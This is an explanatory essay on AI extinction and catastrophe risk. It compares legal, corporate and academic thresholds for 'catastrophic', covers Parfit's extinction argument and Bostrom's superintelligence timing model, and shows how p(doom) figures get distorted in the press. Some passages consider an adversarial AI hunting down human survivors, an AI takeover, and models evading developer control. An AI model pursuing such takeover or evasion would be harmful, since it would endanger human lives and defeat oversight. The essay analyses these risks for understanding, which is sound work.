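Pandemics came closer to posing an extinction threat, and the team judged extinction by pandemic plausible. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Overall, Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility".

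The usual reply is that a capable adversary differs from a passive hazard. Numbers, adaptability and dispersal protect people well against a virus, which doesn't seek out the islands it has missed, or an asteroid, which strikes once. An adversary that wanted everyone dead could look for the survivors, learn from its failures and try again. It could also strike all the refuges together, so their fates would no longer be independent.

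A threat's persistence alone can greatly raise the chance of extinction. In Rodriguez's example of 80 groups, a single disaster that gives each group a 90 per cent chance of dying out causes extinction about once in 5,000 times. An adversary with only a 10 per cent chance each year of finding and destroying any given group would leave nearly all of them after one year. But if it continued for 50 years and no new groups formed, the chance that all 80 would be gone is about 66 per cent.

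This reply shows that humanity's survival of past plagues and winters is poor evidence that it would survive a determined enemy, but not that AI will become one. An AI would need a reason to spend decades eliminating scattered villages, and it would have to keep its own power stations and factories running without human help. Vermeer's team had good reason to separate whether an AI could succeed from whether it would try, but estimating the probability of extinction requires answering both questions.

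The team's choice of three familiar threats also leaves a gap, because an AI more capable than any human scientist might develop technologies that nobody has yet thought to assess. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that might kill people out of indifference by changing the environment on a large scale. This resembles the industrial expansion that accounts for most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. Such a system wouldn't have to find people to kill them, so New Zealand would be no safer than anywhere else.

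## How many deaths do "catastrophic" and "affects billions" stand for?

Under a 2025 California law, an AI model can pose a "catastrophic risk" if it might contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper about extreme warming by Luke Kemp and colleagues, defines a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of humanity, or two billion people today. Most people see the word "catastrophic" without a definition, so they can't tell whether it means dozens of deaths, billions, or something in between.

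### Where laws and companies draw the line

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

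- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

If a hospital's AI system miscalculated doses and 60 patients died, the toll would be high enough, but the incident probably wouldn't count, because a miscalculation is none of these things. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident could meet the definition without killing anyone.

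The threshold dropped to 50 people late in the drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier 2025 version of the bill that set it at more than 100. When the Assembly analysed the bill again in September, the threshold was 50 and the $1 billion figure was unchanged.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, went through the same change. As enacted, it set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replace this with California's term and figures from 1 January 2027, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended definition, as published by the New York State Senate, matches California's almost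 word for word.

The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could hit the country, sets a higher threshold. It grades harm on a five-step scale, and the top step, "catastrophic", begins above 1,000 deaths. The step below runs from 201 to 1,000, so it would include the Riyadh aircraft fire, which killed 301 people. If a terrorist killed that many people with a chemical weapon that an AI model helped to design, the toll would be about six times California's threshold. The register also grades economic damage, disruption to essential services and other effects, and combines the grades, so more than 1,000 deaths wouldn't necessarily put an emergency in the top category overall.

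OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most dangerous things its models might do, concerns "severe harm". A footnote sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that it also works on lesser harms.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be well above this framework's threshold but well below the one in OpenAI's other document.

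The higher threshold may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed a model called Astra as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI at least defines "severe" with figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A risk tolerance also needs a probability, and OpenAI's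 footnote gives the number of deaths that count as severe harm but not the chance of those deaths that the company would accept.

### Where scholars draw it

Researchers who study threats to civilisation use much larger numbers. The lowest cited here is "several million fatalities", which Chin (2025) gives as an example of catastrophic harm in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin's other example is severe disruption of the global social and political order.

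Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that contains Hanson's chapter on heavy tails. In their introduction, they count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, as an influenza pandemic might, but not if it causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, as a major earthquake might. They deliberately left the cutoff between these figures vague, so it could fall anywhere within a thousandfold range.

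Several later authors use a share of the population instead. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of humanity or a comparable impact. Forecasting tournaments have also used 10 per cent. Kemp and colleagues call the loss of 10 per cent of people "global decimation" and reserve "global catastrophic" for a loss of 25 per cent. For both, they also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They place human extinction above both tiers.

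*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), also uses 10 per cent, but applies it to people "affected" rather than people killed. Its examples of catastrophic risks from AI include mass unemployment and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which necessarily kills anyone.

The table converts shares of humanity into numbers of people, using a population of eight billion. Its last column divides each sum of money by the number of people in the same row.

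| Source | Term | People | Other condition | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | *or* more than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | *or* more than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic (top step) | More than 1,000 killed | Separate grade for money, with a top step of tens of billions of pounds | At least £10 million |
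| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | *or* hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Roughly $100 million |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million killed | *or* severe disruption of the global order | None |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million killed | *or* $10 trillion of losses | $1 million |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 800 million affected | Harm is geographically widespread | None |
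| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Global catastrophe | About 800 million killed | *or* a comparable impact | None |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation | 800 million killed | *and* severe disruption of critical systems | None |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophe | 2 billion killed | *and* severe disruption of critical systems | None |

Even without OpenAI's "severe harm", the figures range from 50 people to two billion, so the largest is 40 million times the smallest.

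The comparison is a little unfair because each threshold suits a different purpose. A state legislature wants companies to report dangers while they are still small enough to manage, and a law that covered only risks to 800 million people would hardly ever apply. Kemp and colleagues want to know whether warming could bring down civilisation, and 50 deaths are irrelevant to that question. But a reader who sees a sentence such as "experts warn of catastrophic risk from AI" outside its original context has to guess which purpose the speaker had in mind.

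Nearly all of these thresholds also set a minimum but no maximum. Human extinction would meet California's definition, and OpenAI's "severe harm" includes the "millions of deaths" that its framework mentions as a possible result of a new biological weapon. If a risk is catastrophic in California's sense, we know that the possible toll is above 50 (or the damage above $1 billion), but not how far above.

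Whether the threshold is a fixed number of deaths or a share of the population also changes which past events count as catastrophes. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 50 and 100 million people out of about 1.8 billion, or 3 to 6 per cent. That is five to ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure but less than a tenth of humanity. Neither world war killed a tenth either. Grey and Segerie list the 1918 pandemic as a catastrophe, which fits their definition because the virus infected roughly a quarter to a third of the world. It would not fit if they had written "killed".

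### Why money can stand in for lives

Four of the definitions in the table include a monetary threshold as an alternative to a death toll. An event has to meet only one of the two, so it can count as catastrophic without hurting anybody.

In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread across the world and wiped the computers of shipping firms, drug makers and hospitals. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, and nobody has shown that the attack directly killed anyone. If an AI model did something similar today without human oversight, the damage could be ten times California's threshold, provided that the losses counted as damage to property. New York's amended law explicitly excludes falls in the value of shares. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing incident that cut the share price of a $100 billion company by 1 per cent might have qualified.

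Nobody who chose these figures was judging what a human life is worth, so the last column of the table is not a set of prices for a life. If it were, OpenAI would value a life at a hundred times as much as Bostrom and Ćirković do. California's legislators would have doubled the value of a life during 2025, from $10 million to $20 million, when they cut the number of people from 100 to 50 and left the amount of money unchanged.

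The clauses also don't add different kinds of harm together, as prices would. Imagine that an AI-run attack kills 40 people, seriously injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million a life, the deaths would count as $800 million and the total would be $1.7 billion, well over $1 billion. But the attack would meet neither threshold in California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage. Either threshold is enough on its own, and each is meant to catch a kind of disaster that the other would miss.

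Governments do put a price on small risks of death, but they derive it quite differently. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used this figure, called the value of a statistical life, for 2024, and compares it with the cost of measures such as safer roads. California's $20 million and the earlier draft's $10 million are both fairly close to it, but only by coincidence.

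Financial damage is easier to quantify than deaths, and some definitions give a number only for the damage. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered "mass casualties" or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, covered hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". A reader of either text could use the dollar figure to judge whether a cyberattack counted, but would have to guess how many people a disease outbreak must kill to count.

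The severity that a fixed sum of money represents also changes over time. When Bostrom and Ćirković published their $10 trillion figure in 2008, it was nearly a sixth of the world's yearly output, and today it is less than a tenth. The share of humanity that ten million deaths represents has also fallen, but much more slowly.

Whether Covid-19 counts as catastrophic could depend on the "or" in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. Its official death toll, a little over seven million, is below their threshold of 10 million. But in January 2022 the International Monetary Fund put the expected loss of output at $13.8 trillion, which is above their threshold for economic loss. For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and that passes the death threshold too. The pandemic would have had to kill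 more than fifty times that many people to reach a tenth of humanity.

The "and" in *Climate Endgame* instead narrows the set of events that qualify. A virus that killed a quarter of humanity but left food, power and transport running would not be a global catastrophe under its definition. This seems odd, though the case is so unlikely that it hardly matters in practice.

### "Affected" and killed

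The number in "affects billions" indicates only how many people a disaster affects, though it can make the claim sound more exact than "catastrophic".

Disaster statisticians define "affected" fairly narrowly. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters, in Belgium, runs EM-DAT, the main international disaster database. In EM-DAT, affected people are those who need immediate assistance during an emergency, such as food, water, shelter or medical care. The "total affected" adds the injured and the homeless but excludes the dead, whom the database counts separately, so a disaster that instantly killed everyone on Earth would have a total affected of zero.

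The number affected is nearly always far larger than the number killed, and the ratio between them jumps about from year to year.

| Disasters linked to natural hazards (EM-DAT) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 86,473 | 16,753 |
| Affected | 93.1 million | 167.2 million |
| Affected for each person killed | About 1,080 | About 9,980 |

From 2023 to 2024, the number of people affected rose by 80 per cent while the number killed fell by 81 per cent. A single earthquake in Turkey and Syria caused about two thirds of the 2023 deaths, which explains most of the fall. Earthquakes kill many people where buildings collapse, while floods and droughts tend to kill comparatively few but leave very large numbers needing help. At the 2024 ratio of deaths to people affected, a disaster that affected a billion people in EM-DAT's sense would kill about 100,000. At the 2023 ratio, it would kill about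 930,000. Neither figure would be a sensible forecast for a nuclear winter, because the ratios come from disasters in which most of the world was unharmed and could send help.

Outside statistics, people use "affected" loosely. When Grey and Segerie write that catastrophic risks affect "millions to billions of people", they mean unemployment, surveillance and failing democratic institutions as well as plagues. The low end of that range doesn't quite fit their own threshold of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

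Covid-19 affected nearly everyone alive through some combination of infection, lockdown, lost work, closed borders and bereavement. UNESCO counted about 1.6 billion students out of school or university at the peak of the closures in 2020. Yet the pandemic killed about 0.19 per cent of humanity, or one person in 520, in its first two years, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths.

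Xia and colleagues modelled a famine following a war between Russia and the United States. It would kill five billion people, a share more than 300 times as large. "Affects billions" would be true of both events. On Bostrom's grid, the two disasters would be in the same row but possibly in different columns.

The word "affects" still has some use. A government planning food deliveries needs to know how many people will require help, and it can't learn that from the death toll. Researchers may also not know how many of the people in a disaster's path would die. They could then say so, and give the number they think would need help alongside a range for deaths.

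### What life-years add

A death toll counts every death equally, so a disease that mostly kills people in their eighties can have the same toll as one that mostly kills children. It also leaves out everyone who survives with lasting harm. Public health researchers have two measures meant to fill these gaps.

The first is years of life lost. Researchers look up how many more years each person who died could have expected to live at their age, then add the years together. A million deaths come to 10 million years lost if the victims had ten years left on average, and 65 million if they had 65.

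In *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (2021), Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues applied this to about 1.28 million early deaths from the pandemic and found 20.5 million years lost, an average of 16 per death. If that average held for all 14.9 million excess deaths, the total would be about 238 million years, or 11 days for every person then alive.

A global famine would probably kill people of all ages. If the five billion victims had 40 years left on average, they would lose 200 billion years of life, or 25 years for every person alive at the start. The famine would cause roughly 340 times as many deaths as the pandemic and about 840 times as many lost years of life. The second ratio is larger because the famine's victims would be younger on average.

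The second measure, the disability-adjusted life-year or DALY, adds illness and injury:

DALYs = years of life lost + (number of people ill or injured × years each is ill × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. The disease whose million victims had ten years left might also leave 10 million survivors ill for five years with a condition weighted at 0.2. The deaths and the illness would then contribute 10 million DALYs each, so counting only deaths would miss half of the damage.

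The weights come from surveys in which people compare states of health, and they can change a lot. The Global Burden of Disease study, their main source, cut its weight for blindness from about 0.6 to about 0.2 in its 2010 edition, partly because its surveys had begun to cover health alone rather than welfare in general. One lost year of life had counted as much as less than two years of blindness, and after the change it counted as much as about five. Many disabled people object to any such scale because, they say, it treats their lives as worth less. Others object to counting years at all, because it makes the death of an 80-year-old matter less than that of a 20-year-old. A plain death toll avoids both objections by ignoring age and health.

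A single DALY total also hides the difference between killing people and making them ill. If a mild illness with a disability weight of 0.05 affected all eight billion people for a year and killed nobody, it would cause a loss of 400 million DALYs. Ten million deaths, at 40 years of life lost each, would produce the same total, but only the deaths would qualify as a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's count of deaths. A DALY total is therefore a useful addition to a death toll but a poor replacement for one.

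Both measures cover only the health of people who have lived. They leave out later generations who are never born, as well as lost liberty and schooling, unless those losses make people ill or shorten their lives. The DALY total for covid-19, for example, does not include the months of education that 1.6 billion pupils and students missed in 2020.

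## Is the death of everyone much worse than the death of almost everyone?

Death tolls and DALYs leave out later generations. How much this matters depends on a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* lists his three outcomes as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which makes more difference, the loss of the first 99 per cent or the last 1 per cent.

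Parfit expected most people to think that losing the first 99 per cent of humanity would be worse than losing the last 1 per cent. They would be right about the number of deaths, because with eight billion people alive, the first 99 per cent are 7.92 billion people and the last 1 per cent are 80 million. But Parfit thought the last 1 per cent mattered far more, because they could have descendants. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) summarises Parfit's reason as the permanent loss of all future value if everyone dies.

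Parfit's concern can be added to the arithmetic of expected deaths as one extra term. Let L stand for the loss of the future, in units of the death of everyone now alive. If L is 1, losing the future is as bad as all those deaths, and extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone. The total badness of a risk is then

E[F] + L × q

where E[F] is the expected share killed and q is the chance of extinction. If L is zero, the expected share killed is the only number anyone needs. If L is very large, the chance of extinction outweighs nearly everything else.

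The last 1 per cent matter more than the first 99 if 0.01 + L is greater than 0.99, so L must be above 0.98. That condition is easily met if future people count. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10 million billion lives of normal length. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, L is 1.25 million. Even if each counts only a millionth as much, L is 1.25, which is still high enough for Parfit to be right.

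The sum assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover fully. If they have a 30 per cent chance of recovering, the war destroys 70 per cent of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the other 30 per cent. When L is large, killing the last 1 per cent is worse than killing the first 99 per cent only if the survivors are more likely than not to recover. Parfit's conclusion therefore depends on the survivors' chance of recovery as well as on ethics. Rodriguez expects extinction only if far fewer than eighty million people survive, but she left open whether eighty million would rebuild an industrial society.

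### Who loses if nobody is left?

Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process by which people die out, from "Being Extinct", the state of the world afterwards. Nearly all philosophers agree that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. According to equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so L is zero. According to further-loss views, the state afterwards is bad too, so L is above zero.

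The best argument for an equivalence view is that there is no loss unless somebody suffers it. Once everyone is dead, nobody misses the future, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. On this view, extinction is just the largest possible death toll. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, considers a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children and the last people die of old age. It is hard to say whom this has wronged. The philosopher Jan Narveson concludes that humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself.

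The same case leads other people to the opposite conclusion. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The most direct argument for this view is that happy lives are good, so a universe without them lacks something good. Those who add up all future happiness get enormous values of L. Some count digital people running on planet-sized computers, and estimate that the Milky Way could support 10^45 such people per century.

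Such totals depend on the belief that creating a happy person makes the world better, which many people reject. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sorts the possible positions into three: that it would be worse if later generations existed, that it would be worse if they didn't, and that, under certain conditions, neither is worse. Some arguments for a further loss do not depend on adding up happiness. Torres lists the argument that extinction would leave great projects unfinished, such as a complete science of the universe. Another is that humans may be the only beings anywhere who can choose an act because it is right.

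A third position is pro-extinctionism, the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. On this view, L is negative. Most of its supporters still object to killing anyone to bring about extinction.

A very large L implies trades that few people would accept. At 1.25 million, for example, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth more than preventing a war that is certain to kill half of humanity. An L of zero also seems wrong to anyone who thinks something would be lost if the last generation died peacefully. Many people probably hold a view in between, and those who do need both the chance of extinction and the expected share of people killed to judge how bad a risk is.

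### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. The lower figure also makes it easier to agree with Parfit, because losing the last 20 per cent is worse than losing the first 80 if L is above 0.6.

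Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, each with a different version of the question, and later repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
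|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit had guessed, most people disagreed with him. Only about a fifth of respondents shared his view when they were given no extra information. Among Oxford students, 37 per cent agreed with him, and 77 per cent did when the question described a wonderful future. Of 28 people devoted to reducing existential risks, 24 agreed with him without any extra information.

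Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and don't think about the long term unless something reminds them. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterility results fit it less well, because most people still thought the first 80 per cent mattered more even though nobody dies in that version. Among Americans, the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant.

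Besides directing attention to the future, the reminder told participants that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed most people, which the basic version did not mention. Participants who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people therefore had a good reason to change their answers. Participants may also have taken the instruction to "remember to consider" the long term as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Schubert and colleagues caution that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views.

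The original researchers ran the American and Oxford replications themselves, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original study but addresses different questions. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent of people said extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

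The researchers showed Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. The three that respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two are further-loss reasons. Respondents also tended to consider extinction bad even if it was painless, which suggests that few of them put L at exactly zero.

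They don't seem to put it very high either. Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and below reducing poverty and homelessness. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, but they said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's top priority. A low ranking might also reflect doubt that money spent on prevention would achieve much, so it is only weak evidence about L.

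### Sharing the risk or sharing the fate

A planner who ignores future generations still has to decide how much it matters who bears a risk and whether people die together. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney 1980) showed that spreading risk evenly conflicts with avoiding many deaths at once. Sarin illustrates the problem in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1983) with four gambles on the lives of two people. Like the gambles on the whole world compared earlier, all four have the same expected number of deaths, here one.

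| Gamble | Each person's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides whether both die or neither does | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Each person has a separate coin | 50% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin picks the victim | 50% and 50% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| The planner names the victim | 100% and 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A planner who wants to avoid many deaths at once prefers either of the bottom two gambles, in which the two people never die together. She ranks separate coins next and a single coin for both people last.

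Now suppose another planner wants to make the risks more even. If two people run independent risks, the chance that both die is one risk multiplied by the other. It is 9 per cent with risks of 90 and 10 per cent, and 25 per cent with risks of 50 per cent each, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Evening out the risks without changing their sum always makes it more likely that both people die, and increases the chance that neither dies by the same amount. A planner who judges results only by the number of deaths, and who always welcomes more even risks, therefore has to prefer an equal chance of two deaths or none to one certain death. She ranks a single coin for both people first, separate coins second and one certain death last, which is the reverse of the other planner's order.

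The economist John Broome objected that this planner would see no difference between choosing the victim by coin toss and naming one, because exactly one person dies either way. Most people would call the coin toss fairer. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, accordingly distinguished fairness of process from fairness of outcome. Choosing the victim by coin toss is a fair process with an unequal outcome, while a single toss that decides whether both people live or both die is fair in both respects.

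Sarin combines these concerns in a formula with separate weights for avoiding large death tolls and for giving people the same fate. In his example, the three gambles with equal risks tie when the weight on a shared fate is a quarter of the weight on avoiding large tolls. Above that ratio, flipping one coin for both people is best, and below it, flipping one coin to pick the victim is best. Two planners who agree on every probability can therefore choose opposite policies if they weigh the two concerns differently.

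Neither concern about large tolls nor concern for shared fate supports Parfit's view that the death of everyone is much worse than the death of 99 per cent. Sarin's example measures the badness of a large toll by the square of the share killed, so the first 99 per cent of deaths add 0.98 and the last 1 per cent add 0.02. His measure of shared fate, on which a higher score is better, is 0.96 when 99 per cent of people die and 1 when everyone does. By that measure, killing the survivors would be a slight improvement. Anyone who holds Parfit's view needs a reason that concerns the future.

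### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk treated the loss of the future as the main harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks when, if ever, launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

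(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, life expectancy is 42 years, two more than without the launch, although nearly every possible outcome is immediate death for everyone.

Bostrom told a reader that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that the model leaves out many important factors. The paper also says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But some of its wording is less careful. The table of break-even risks is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

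The 97 per cent figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. The break-even risk falls to 33 per cent if success adds only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, and to about 44 per cent if success brings the full 1,400 years but people value each year of life 3 per cent less for every year they have to wait for it.

In Bostrom's further models, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, life expectancy is then highest if people wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly 2.5 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes during that year.

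Other versions allow for a better quality of life after success, or for people who value an extra decade less the longer they already expect to live. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists for researchers to test. The best plan is then often to develop the AI quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries. He also notes that old or ill people have more reason than others to want an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one.

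In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people killed. One reader replied that, under the model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people for certain to give the other 3 per cent very long lives. The reader found this horrible, but thought a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone was even worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Sarin's measure of shared fate captures the second point, but neither point covers the loss of later generations.

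Including that loss greatly changes the result. Ten million billion future lives of 70 years each come to about 88 million years for every person now alive. If extinction means losing that much life, launching is better than never launching only when the risk is below about 1 in 64,000. This assumes that humanity would otherwise be safe and that later generations would gain nothing from superintelligence, and Bostrom would dispute both assumptions.

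The simplest model also counts only years of life, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment. Bostrom writes that the tolerable chance of launching a superintelligence with the wrong goals could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent, since such an AI might not kill everyone. Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die in an AI takeover. If the other half then lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be about 700 years, and under the model, launching an AI that was certain to take over would be better than not launching it.

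In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. He also thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey for this. His strongest criticism is of accepting a 95 per cent risk, yet Bostrom's basic timing model supports taking that risk at once only if safety research makes no progress.

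Häggström makes a stronger point when he says that he himself cares about future generations. He is alive now, so an analysis of what is good for living people could include that preference. Bostrom considers people's concern only for others who are already alive. Many of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed also cited a duty to future generations. Counting only living people therefore doesn't make L zero if many of them want humanity to continue.

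Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's own analogy strengthens this objection, because he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and a surgeon would normally get that patient's consent first.

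## What event does a "probability of doom" refer to?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." By the next morning two colleagues had backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AIs that may become smarter than people, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

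*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted all three posts and summarized them as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon's post gave that deadline, and it reported what other people believe, without a probability. Hubinger gave his own probability that AI kills every human by about September 2036. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, gave no number and included outcomes other than extinction (full post reprinted in *Are We Cooked?*, Revkin, 2026).

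People in the AI industry call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". But Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that doom is "in the eye of the beholder". Some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two such figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but he isn't necessarily more worried about extinction, because things could go really badly and still leave most people alive.

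### How the claim changed in retelling

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". The date, which may have come from Coxon's post, makes the claim much stronger because the end of 2030 was little more than four years away. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent risk over ten years amounts to about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. A 10 per cent risk by then would imply about 22 per cent over ten years.

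Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "greater than" and added that this was the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post doesn't contain. If there were a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would be in place, and they would remove the danger completely, a 10 per cent risk without them would be a 5 per cent risk overall. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, changed the death toll from everyone to "billions", which could describe human extinction or a famine that left three billion people alive.

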